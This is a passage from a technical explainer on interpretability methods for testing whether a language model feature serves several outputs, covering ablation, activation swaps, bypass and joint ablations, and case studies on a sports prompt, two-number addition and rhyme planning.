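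They often had to set features below zero to change the model's prediction. They suspect that their features capture the mechanisms only partly, so the model still has some of the information when a feature is at zero. Strong steering is therefore useful for finding a node's role, but it is weaker evidence that the node played that role in the normal run, because such values may never occur without steering.

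For this reason, the researcher should fill in the table at several strengths, such as half the original activation, zero, and minus one, two and five times the original. If the basketball feature is shared, all three outputs should start to fall while the control is still flat. If the outputs have fallen by 8 and the control by 6 at minus five times the original, that part of the curve is weak evidence for or against sharing. The three outputs need not fall at the same rate, since one may depend on the node more than another.

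### Forced text and free generation

When the outputs are successive tokens, the effect table depends on the text in the model's context. In free generation, the model generates the text that follows the intervention, so a later word may change only because an earlier one did.

Forced text, the same fixed continuation with and without the intervention, removes this ambiguity. For output y_t, the change is

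Δ_t = log P_changed(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)) − log P_normal(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where x is the prompt and y_1 to y_(t−1) are the earlier words of the continuation, identical in both terms. The later word can then change only through the model's activations. Forcing a second text as well shows how much the earlier word matters by itself. If the node is the "name a sport" feature, the results might be:

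| Log probability of "hoop" | Node intact | Node removed |
|---|---|---|
| After "basketball" | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| After "football" | −4.0 | −4.1 |

In this invented case, changing the earlier word lowers "hoop" by 3.5, while removing the node lowers it by only 0.1. The feature helps choose the sport, and the written word then leads the model to "hoop".

Forced text can also make a node look less important than it is. Once the continuation contains "basketball", the model can get the topic from that word and may not use the feature at "Jordan" to predict "hoop", even if it would have done so in a text that never named the sport. The researcher should therefore also force continuations that don't name the sport, such as "He scores by getting the ball into the". In addition, a model with the node removed might never have written the forced words, so its response to them may be unusual. Using several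 continuations reduces the risk that the result depends on one odd sentence.

Free generation is still needed to measure the total effect on what the model writes, including the part that passes through its own words. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compiled something close to an effect table this way. They steered features of Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT up and down on 12 prompts, which concerned the assistant's identity, assigned it a persona or asked for a story. For each feature, another language model judged 72 steered answers in six groups, one for each combination of prompt type and steering direction. They kept a feature if at least 10 of the 12 answers in at least two groups showed its effect. This method can show that a feature changes both stories and personas. But they steered at every position and the wording of the answers diverged, so the results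 don't establish that several words used one activation.

### Swapping the node's value

If a node controls which sport the model writes about, replacing its value should both lower the old outputs and raise the right new ones. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, the donor, which names the footballer Lionel Messi instead of Jordan. Before looking at the results, they write down the expected changes: "basketball" to "soccer", "court" to "field" and "hoop" to "goal". They then copy the node's value from the donor into the Jordan run. With sparse features, this usually means switching off the basketball feature and switching on the soccer feature at the same position, so the tested node is a small group of features.

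The forced text must not name the sport, or the old word would compete with the new activation. One solution is to write a separate continuation for each output, such as "He plays on a" for "court" and "field". The activation at "Jordan" is identical across continuations because they all follow the same opening.

For each output i, let d_i be the logit of the new word minus that of the old one. The swap's success is the share of the gap between the two prompts that it closes:

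r_i = (d_i(swapped) − d_i(original)) / (d_i(donor) − d_i(original))

If d_i is −4 on the Jordan prompt, +5 on the Messi prompt and +4.1 after the swap, r_i is 8.1 / 9, or 0.9. Values near 1 for all three outputs would be strong evidence of a shared node, because general damage is very unlikely to raise three specific words. One control is to check the player's country. If the swap also makes the model say that Jordan is from Argentina, the node carries the player's identity and not only the sport. A second control is a donor prompt about another basketball player, which should change none of the three outputs.

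*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used the same kind of score for one output per prompt. GPT-2 small had to supply the recipient's name at the end of sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. Munigety copied the output of one attention head at a time from a run with one pair of names into a run with another pair. Copying one head in layer 9 gave a score of 1.02, so that head alone was enough to shift the answer fully to the one from the first run. Two other heads also had clearly positive scores, so a score near 1 shows that a node can set the output but doesn't rule out that other nodes can too.

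A successful swap of a larger node is weaker evidence of sharing. Copying the entire residual vector at "Jordan" would transfer everything the model had computed there, and the three outputs could depend on three different parts of it. The evidence is much stronger if all three outputs change after a swap of one feature or a small group of features.

### Changing the input but holding the node fixed

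The swap changes the node and keeps the prompt. The opposite experiment measures the bypass, meaning everything in the prompt that reaches an output without going through the node. The researcher replaces Jordan with Messi but holds the node at the value it had for Jordan. Whatever change remains must have taken another route:

bypass_i = (d_i(new prompt, old node value) − d_i(original)) / (d_i(donor) − d_i(original))

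The denominator is the same as for the swap. Suppose the bypass is 0.1 for "basketball", 0.2 for "court" and 0.8 for "hoop". Then most of the information about the sport reaches the first two outputs through the node, but most of it reaches "hoop" by other paths. Ablation could miss this difference because it only shows that an output depends on the node to some degree.

If the effects of the two routes add up, the swap score and the bypass sum to 1. If either route can set the output alone, both scores are close to 1 and the total is close to 2, which indicates a backup. If the output changes only when both routes agree, neither swapping the node nor changing the prompt with the node held fixed has an effect, and the total is close to 0. A researcher who had run only the swap would then wrongly conclude that the output doesn't use the node.

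The result applies only to the kind of prompt change that was tested. A node might carry all of the difference between prompts about Jordan and Messi but none of the difference between a question about Jordan's sport and one about his birthplace.

### Removing several nodes at once

Backups are the main reason to remove nodes together. Write Δ_i(m) for the effect of removing node m on output i, Δ_i(b) for that of removing a possible backup b, and Δ_i(m, b) for that of removing both. The interaction is

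I_i = Δ_i(m, b) − Δ_i(m) − Δ_i(b)

If removing m changes "hoop" by −0.2, removing b changes it by −0.1 and removing both changes it by −2.4, the interaction is −2.1. Each node can largely replace the other. Random pairs of nodes are the right control, because removing two nodes also does more general damage than removing one.

Removing two nodes together can overturn a conclusion from the effect table. Suppose removing m lowers "basketball" by 2 but "hoop" by almost nothing, so m looks private to "basketball". If removing m and b together lowers "hoop" far more than removing b alone, then m can serve "hoop" as well, and b's presence hid this when only m was removed.

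Testing every pair soon takes a lot of compute, since 100 nodes form 4,950 pairs. The researcher can use less by removing m and looking for features that become more active. The library that Hanna and colleagues built returns the activations needed for this. This method won't reveal a backup that was already active and stays at the same level, so the researcher should also test other nodes that had a large share of the path weight.

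Munigety removed features individually and together in GPT-2 small. Before any intervention, the correct name led the wrong one by 3.73 logits on average, and removing one feature that responds to a particular name reduced this lead by 0.7 logits. With fifteen such features removed, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. Munigety concludes that the features are causal but not necessary. Much of the information was probably elsewhere, since the fifteen features explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the full set. But the result is limited evidence for backups, because each feature responds mainly to one name, so most of the fifteen were probably inactive on any given prompt. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because the correct name's lead can shrink considerably before the answer changes. Measuring changes in the logits for each name would be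 a better test.

### Why single ablations often show little

An effect close to zero is weak evidence that an output doesn't use a node, because the feature tested may be only a fragment of that node. In the graph for "DAG", three features were active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts, and all three supported the same later features. Removing one leaves the other two. The researcher can test such a group together, but should choose its members before seeing which choice gives the desired pattern.

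Another possibility is redundancy, where other features already carry the same information. Cho, Wu and colleagues measured this by removing a single-word feature from the residual stream and then computing the word's rank among all tokens at that layer, as if that layer were the model's last. In Gemma-3-1B, the rank at most doubled for 91% of features from one family of sparse autoencoders, but for only 68% from another. Both families were tested on the same model, so at least part of the apparent redundancy depends on how the autoencoder divides the activations into features. For a third family, tested on two other models, the figure was 96% to 98%.

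In self-repair, by contrast, the replacement happens only after the intervention, when a later part that was inactive or doing something else responds to the missing information and makes up for some of the loss. To measure it, the researcher removes the node twice, once letting the later parts respond and once freezing them at their original activations. If an output falls by 0.3 in the first run and by 1.8 in the second, self-repair made up for 1.5. The researcher must leave the routes under test unfrozen, or the freezing will also block the node's own effect. Kamath and colleagues did something similar when they froze the attention of other heads in the "Aunt Sally" example.

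Cho, Wu and colleagues found that removing features in late layers reduced the logit of the word associated with them 13–30 times as much as removing features in early layers. Early removals caused 4–16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed. A small change in the final logits is therefore less informative for an early node than for a late one, which is another reason to take the random controls from the same layer as the node being tested.

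### Constrained patching and the limits of the graph

Features from a cross-layer transcoder need a special intervention because each can write to many layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. Subtracting its contribution at layer 2 may already change the output of layer 3, so subtracting its contribution at layer 3 as well would count part of the effect twice.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, take the MLP outputs from the normal run and remove the feature's contribution to each. They then hold these altered outputs and the attention patterns fixed while they recompute the layers above the range. With iterative patching, they instead recompute the features within the range so that one change can cause another, but errors from repeatedly translating activations into features can build up. Hanna and colleagues'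 library uses iterative patching by default and also offers the constrained version.

A successful constrained patching experiment can be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of a token. When the researcher suppresses A, B is almost certain to fall, because the graph and the intervention use the same fixed connection between them. The experiment tests the graph mainly by showing whether C and the token's logit also fall.

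The choice of range can make a shared node seem to serve only one output. The "Analytics" features in the acronym example affect "DAG" mainly through features in layer 13 and above. If the range includes those layers, their MLP outputs can't respond and much of the effect disappears. If a node reaches output 1 directly but output 2 only through a feature in layer 13, a range that ends at layer 10 would show both effects, while one that ends at layer 15 might show only the first. Ameisen and colleagues usually choose the end of the range that suppresses the logit most. When comparing outputs, it is better to use the same ranges for all of them and report the results for each range. The researcher should also repeat the test with attention free to change, because a node may serve a later output by influencing where a head attends.

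Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. In graphs for 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn, over a range of layers that ended two layers above it, and recorded the relative change in the activations of later features. The Spearman correlation between this change and the graph's influence score was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. So the graph is a reasonably good guide to which features will respond. But the comparison used absolute values, so it doesn't test whether the graph correctly predicts the direction of each effect. It also measured effects on features, not on outputs.

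In a second check, the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the corrected copy used to build the graph, then compared how activations changed across the whole network. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. A graph's prediction that a node in layer 3 serves three outputs at the top of an 18-layer model is therefore much less reliable than its prediction about the node's effect on a feature in layer 4.

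### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a node is necessary by checking whether the output gets worse without it. The swap tests whether the node's value is sufficient to set the output while the rest of the prompt stays the same. A node can pass either test and fail the other, so the two results together are more informative than either alone. The rows below assume that the controls did not change.

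| All outputs fall after ablation | All outputs follow the swap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A shared node that determines the content of the outputs |
| Yes | No | A shared node that the outputs need, but whose value doesn't choose between the alternatives |
| No | Yes | A shared node with a backup |
| No | No | No shared role, a fragment of a larger node, or an output that follows only when two routes agree |

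A general "say a sport" feature could produce the second pattern. The model might need it to name any sport, but its value would be the same for Jordan and Messi, so swapping it between them would change nothing. Necessity and sufficiency are also matters of degree. If an output's logit falls by 0.7 but is still the highest, the output depends on the node, but the model doesn't need the node to produce it.

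Even the first pattern doesn't prove that the researcher has found the only mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an intervention supports only a claim about its effect under the tested conditions. If changing an activation alters how often a model refuses requests, that doesn't show that this activation alone controls refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. They also point out that several explanations may fit the results of every intervention a researcher has made. For example, one feature that serves two outputs would give the same effect table as two features that the transcoder has merged into one. Only an intervention on a finer unit could distinguish these cases.

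In Munigety's results, the features for names still became active in much the same way after changes such as rewording the sentences, but their effects on the output were substantially weaker. The attention head in layer 9 kept a score of 0.96 on reworded sentences. To claim that a node is shared beyond one prompt, a researcher should therefore repeat the whole table with other wordings, not just check that the node is still active.

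### Checking the tests on known circuits

The best way to check the tests themselves is to run them on a model whose circuit the researchers built, so that they know the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues, who used synthetic examples and circuits already found in transformers to test whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it and whether it contains unnecessary parts. These are useful checks on a circuit for one behaviour, but they don't show that an effect table can distinguish a shared node from a private one.

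Munigety also compared the patching results with an earlier account of the same task in GPT-2 small, and the highest-scoring heads matched. This is encouraging, but the earlier account also came from experiments on a trained model, so both could have missed the same parts of the circuit. A direct check of the shared-node test would need a model with one node that serves two outputs, another that serves only one, and a backup for the shared node. In such a model, single ablations should miss the shared node, while the swap and the joint ablation should find it.

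## Rival answers at one position: a sports question and a sum

The tokens "basketball" and "football" are rival answers for the position after "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The numbers 95 and 85 are also rivals after "36+59=" if the vocabulary has a single token for each. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the model reached the right answer to each prompt, then suppressed parts of the resulting graphs. In both cases, several paths lead to the right answer, and some of them also promote wrong ones.

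### The sport and the name

The graph for the Jordan prompt in the 18-layer model has two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and runs through features for sport and for naming a sport, which raise the logits of "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other starts at Jordan's name and runs through basketball features, which raise the "basketball" logit and lower the "football" logit. The name and the words "sport of" also connect to the "basketball" logit by direct edges, which pass only through attention heads.

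The rival sports therefore share the path from "sport", which promotes both of them over a word like "Tuesday" but doesn't separate them. The path from the name does separate them, though it also promotes words other than "football".

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one supernode at a time. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the answer's logit but a comparatively small effect on the other supernode. A supernode for discussions of basketball lies between the name and the answer, and suppressing it also had a large effect on the logit. They conclude that the two paths run in parallel.

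Half of this result probably follows from the word order. "Jordan" comes before "plays" and "sport", so suppressing features at "sport" could not have changed features at "Jordan". Suppressing the name features left the sport features mostly intact, and this half of the result is informative. The experiment also kept the attention patterns fixed, so it could not have shown whether the word "sport" makes an attention head retrieve Jordan's sport rather than his birthplace. If it does, the paths depend on each other in the normal model.

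The "Michael Jordan" supernode is also a mixed group. It contains an early feature for the full name, features that respond to "Michael", features for other celebrities, and some that also respond to unrelated things, including one that is more active on "synergy" than on Jordan. Suppressing them all together doesn't show whether "basketball" and "football" depend on the same features.

In an effect table for this prompt, the published description fills only the column for the answer:

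| Supernode suppressed | "basketball" | "football" | "Tuesday" (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sport" | large effect | no figure; the graph implies a fall | no figure |
| "Michael Jordan" | large effect | no figure; the graph implies a rise | no figure |
| "basketball discussion" | large effect | no figure; the graph implies a rise | no figure |

Only the "football" column would test the claim about sharing. If suppressing the name also lowered "football", the name features would probably be supplying more general information, such as the fact that Jordan is an athlete.

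### A sum with several paths

Ameisen and colleagues present results from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The 18-layer model has similar families of features, but they are less precise. It gets 98.6% of such sums right, compared with 100% for Haiku.

With addition, researchers can check a feature on every problem of a given kind. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation at the "=" sign on a grid, with one number along each axis. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal stripe, and one for a particular pair of last digits appears as evenly spaced points.

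The graph for 36+59 has three main paths. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On a low-precision path, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 activate other lookup features, which activate a feature for sums near 92. A third path carries the size of the sum at moderate precision. The paths meet in a late feature for sums ending in 95, and together they produce the answer.

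This method doesn't require the carrying step that people use when adding on paper. If the estimate of the sum is off by less than 5, only one number within that range has the right last digit. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95, since 85 and 105 are too far away.

In an invented example with only two paths, the last-digit path adds 3 to the logit of every number ending in 5, and the magnitude path adds 3 to the logit of every number from 88 to 96.

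| Candidate | Both paths | Last-digit path removed | Magnitude path removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 85 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 92 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With both paths, 95 is about 20 times as likely as 85 or 92. Without the last-digit path it ties with 92, and without the magnitude path it ties with 85. The outputs 95 and 85 share the last-digit path, so the model doesn't have a separate circuit for each output. It doesn't have a single circuit for all outputs either, because 85 and 92 share no path. The Jordan prompt is similar, since "basketball" depends on two paths and one of them also supports every other sport. In Haiku, the contributions don't just add up as they do in this example, because the paths also combine in the feature for 95 before they reach the output.

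### What 98 and 91 do and don't show

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting each supernode to the negative of its original value. Negating the feature for numbers ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path, including the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95. The feature for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing the features for numbers near 30 and near 59 weakened the magnitude path but not the last-digit path. Each path can be disrupted while the other keeps working, which is good evidence that they are separate.

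Ameisen and colleagues warn readers to be skeptical of "numerology" that tries to explain the exact wrong answers. For example, the model might have answered 98 because, with the 6 gone, it added 9 to itself, got 18 and kept the 8. But by the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for 9 should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, and it answered 91. Making the feature for 6 negative pushes the model into an unusual state rather than putting a 9 in the 6's place, and the last digit may then depend on whatever weaker signals remain. The more reliable finding is that both wrong answers stayed in the nineties, as one would expect with the magnitude path intact. A swap would allow a more exact prediction, since replacing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 6 and 8 should change the answer to 94.

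They also suppressed later parts of the last-digit path. Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of 5, while suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider band. They suggest that the wider band may come from the feature for sums near 92. These results cover several rival answers at once, so they are closer to a full row of an effect table than the results of 98 and 91, which show only the top answer.

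The published account still does not report separate logit changes for 85 and 92, the two rival answers that would test the sharing most directly. If the account is right, suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 should lower the logits of 95 and 85 but not 92, and suppressing the magnitude features should lower the logits of 95 and 92 but not 85. The rows for matched random features and for weaker and stronger versions of each intervention are also empty.

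### From one sum to 10,000

The graph for 36+59 shows what the lookup feature contributed to one answer. To find out what it does in other sums, Ameisen and colleagues looked at global weights, the connections between features that stay the same on every prompt. The simplest kind measures how well the directions that a source feature s writes match the direction that a target feature t reads:

V(s→t) = (Σ_l d_s,l) · e_t

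Here d_s,l is the vector that s writes at layer l, e_t is the direction that t reads, and the sum runs from the layer of s to the layer just before t. On any prompt, the direct contribution of s to t through the residual stream is V(s→t) times the activation of s.

Many of these weights are misleading. Millions of features write to the same residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them by accident, even if they are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together, but this handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active alongside it. For addition, they used a simpler remedy, keeping only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense given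 the features' plots. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

The model can reuse these parts across many sums. Of the 10,000 sums, 200 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in either order. A lookup feature that responds to all of them contributes to 19 different answers, from 15 to 195. A feature for any sum ending in 5 covers 1,000 sums and 20 answers. The sums share features but not activations, because each sum is a separate run. The weights give a reason to expect the same paths in other sums, but they leave out connections through attention and describe the transcoder rather than the MLP blocks it stands in for. Suppressing the features in those other sums would be a stronger test.

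The lookup features seem to exist because one step isn't enough to recognise a sum. If h(a, b) is what a feature receives in total from the numbers a and b, before its threshold applies, then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The model has to recognise pairs of digits first and combine them afterwards. This is why the sharing increases with depth: a lookup feature serves one pair of digits, and the sum feature after it serves all pairs with the same last digit.

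### Heuristics, digits or waves

Earlier work on single neurons suggested that models add by combining many rough rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a sparse set of important neurons in several models. Each neuron follows a simple heuristic, such as activating when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. The unordered combination of these heuristics, which the researchers called a "bag of heuristics", explained most of the models' accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues found similar heuristics in Haiku but prefer "graph of heuristics", because the early ones feed into more precise later ones. Almost none of the features represent the complete answer until the last layers.

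Other researchers describe the same ability in terms of waves. As *Close enough?* reports, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that models represent numbers on a helix and build the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b. Ameisen and colleagues consider this largely compatible with their results, since a helix also combines the size of a number with its remainders. But some important features in their graphs, such as those for numbers that start with 9 or 95, don't fit a description in terms of waves.

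Another possibility is that models compute each digit separately. *Close enough?* (2026) cites Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that write a three-digit number as one token. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites Levy and Geva, who similarly found a separate group of neurons for each decimal place. Comparing a model's support for the rival answers 89 and 99 could help distinguish a tens-digit circuit from Haiku's magnitude path. A tens-digit circuit would support 99 along with 95, while a path for sums near 92 should support 89 more than 99.

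Evidence from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct suggests that the model represents a sum's rough size rather than its exact tens digit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same 10,000 sums through individual neurons. They scored each neuron by how often its contribution was higher on a sum with a given last digit than on one without it, where 0.5 is chance. For every last digit, they found a neuron that scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may approximate the whole sum instead. One scored 0.93 both for sums with a tens digit of 3 and for sums with a tens digit of 4. Some last-digit neurons also scored high for neighbouring digits, including one in layer 20 that scored 0.91 for 6 and 0.92 for 7. Scores for remainders after division by 3,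 7 or 9, which shouldn't matter in base 10, were close to chance. All these scores are based on estimated contributions, not on measured effects of removing a neuron.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did remove neurons, in the base version of the same model. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A group with period T works like a clock face with T hours. Each neuron in the group contributes an arrow, and the arrows add up to one that points to the sum's remainder after division by T. For 95, the clock with period 10 points to 5, which leaves 85 and 95 tied. The clock with period 100 separates them, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so 94 and 95 point in almost the same direction. Those two numbers point in opposite directions on the clock with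 period 2. The short periods therefore correspond roughly to Haiku's last-digit path, and the long ones to its magnitude path.

Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping these neurons and removing all the others in that layer's MLP cut it only to 86%. Most of the added errors were on sums of two large numbers, so the set may lack some neurons with long periods. Nearly all sums appear to share this small set, although different answers draw on different neurons within it.

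These results also revise the explanation for lookup features, which assumed that each unit applies a threshold to a sum. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two separate readings of its input, so the constraint on threshold units doesn't apply, and lookup features may be less necessary in Llama than in Haiku's graphs. Feucht and colleagues caution that their mechanism may not generalise beyond the one model they studied.

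Removing transcoder features instead of neurons has a similar effect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that removing 87 transcoder features for addition from the same layer lowered accuracy to 30.6%, compared with 23.6% for removing the 28 neurons. But 63 of those features write in nearly the same direction as a single neuron, so the two results are only partly independent.

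Accuracy over thousands of sums doesn't measure how removing a neuron affects each rival answer. Feucht and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they removed only the two neurons with period 2, one of which responds to odd sums and the other to even sums. Probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, which general damage would probably not favour. If the two neurons work the same way on 36+59, they support 93 and 97 as well as 95, and removing them should mainly raise the probability of 94 and 96.

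## Successive words: planning a rhyme

The words of a sentence are outputs at successive positions, unlike rival answers, which compete for one position. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word had to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense, and the words before it had to lead up to it.

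The model could produce the rhyme in two ways, which researchers call planning and improvisation. In planning, it selects "rabbit" at the line break, before writing any of the second line, and uses the resulting activation to choose both "like" and "rabbit". In improvisation, it computes each word afresh from the text so far and selects a rhyme only when the line is about to end. The activation at the line break is a shared node for the words of the line if the model plans, whereas these words have only the earlier text in common if it improvises.

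A couplet is the clearest test of a shared node within one completion because the word "rabbit" doesn't appear in the text until the end. In the Jordan example, the model can predict "hoop" from the written word "basketball". But "rabbit" isn't yet in the text when the model predicts "like", so if "like" depends on "rabbit", the dependence must run through an activation. The line break is a good place to look for that activation because it comes after the words that determine the rhyme and before every word that has to lead up to it. The sound of "grab it", however, remains available from the text throughout the second line. An experiment therefore has to distinguish a rhyme the model prepared in advance from one it produced late by using that sound.

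### The line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When the researchers traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found that rhyme features on "it" led to features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line-break token. These led to features for saying "rabbit" just before the model wrote the word. The researchers had instead expected improvisation, with features for the sound and features for the meaning jointly promoting "rabbit" at the last moment.

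To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They did this at one token after another, measuring the probability of the final word each time. Only the intervention at the newline had an effect. Suppression could not have had an effect elsewhere, because the planned-word features were active only at the newline. The lack of effect from adding "green" at other tokens is more informative, since that could have worked at any position.

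They also drew a graph for the word "like", which contained the same "rabbit" features at the newline. Here those features promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to a different phrase that suited the other candidate: "His hunger was a powerful habit". Both versions of the line begin with "His hunger was", so the model had processed the same text in both runs when it produced the first word that differed, and the change must have come through activations. This is good evidence that the "rabbit" features contribute to both "like" and "rabbit", but weaker evidence about "starving", because by then the text itself had changed.

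The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of them. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which fits the moonlit scene but doesn't rhyme. In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

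The 70% measures how often the newline can control the line, not how often it normally does. Without intervening, the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that their transcoder may have missed some features or that the model may not always plan. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) notes that the study doesn't report how often the newline was the most effective position across poems.

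In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning if it promoted a word that the model would write later, and if suppressing it early changed the next word and at least one word in between and removed the later word from the output. No feature in this poem met both criteria. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only immediately before that word. Some of the features behind it responded to sounds such as "et" and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Gemma-2-2B thus seems to improvise, as the Anthropic researchers had expected Haiku to do.

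### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word some positions later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent "Austin" at "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would probably follow "Texas" either way, so this would be forward planning only. A representation is a shared node for several words of the line only if it also affects the words before the planned word.

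A researcher may be able to predict a later word from the activations even if neither condition holds. For example, a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would allow such predictions without planning anything.

Hanna and Ameisen first tested Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on tasks that require looking one word ahead. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the next word is "accountant". Only the 14B model did this consistently, while the two smallest models always chose "a". In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and promoted features for saying "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where a model had got it wrong. The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all other features, which suggests that the "accountant" features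 raise the logit of "an" partly through the "an" features, not only directly. Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because "a" is the default.

Some of the smaller models worked out the later word but didn't use it to choose the verb before it. When asked how many dogs were left, they calculated the right number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines, and the 14B model produced a full rhyme for about 60% of them. Its circuits mostly looked like improvisation. Towards the end of the second line, features for being near the end of a line of poetry became active. They made attention heads attend to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound were active, and copy that sound forward.

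To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the condition fairly well. To test for backward planning, the researchers took the lines written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model supply it. If the steered lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them than after the original lines, but it produced the rhyme about equally often after both.

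Steering had still changed the words in the middle of the lines, but that alone does not establish backward planning, because the changed words must also make the planned word more likely. Hanna and Ameisen found hints of planning over a few words. In some couplets, a feature for saying "night" was active before the model began the phrase "in the night". When they steered with similar features in children's stories, the larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word the feature represented.

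### Steering at the end of the first line

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with a simpler method that needs no transcoder. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", and wrote 105 first lines for each with the help of another language model. From 85 of these lines they computed a steering vector:

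v = 1.5 × (average activation on lines with the new rhyme − average activation on lines with the old rhyme)

They added v to the residual stream at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. For each pair of rhymes, the model then wrote the second line 50 times for each of the 20 remaining first lines.

Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. Most produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, and only two of the weakest fell well short. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

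Steering at the two positions provides different evidence. Steering at "wing" towards "-ight" is much like replacing "wing" with a word such as "light", so the model can look up the new sound when it writes later words. A model that improvises would respond to this as well as one that plans. The newline has no sound, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from the earlier text. If steering there changes the rhyme, the model must be able to use information stored at the newline when it writes later words.

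Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma2 9B that fits this account. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after a first line with that rhyme, but not on the newline after the second line, when no rhyme is due. A feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the same words but not specifically to the newline after them. Steering at the newline doesn't work well in that model either.

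The Gemma models may store a sound more than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer them between "night" and "light" at the newline, the probability of the word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" look more specific, and the researchers suggest that planning for single words may appear only in larger models. If so, the newline is a shared node in all of these models, but the later words share a choice of word in Haiku and mainly a constraint on sound in the Gemma models.

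### A rhyme that the model stores but doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined separately whether the newline contains the rhyme and whether the model uses it there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

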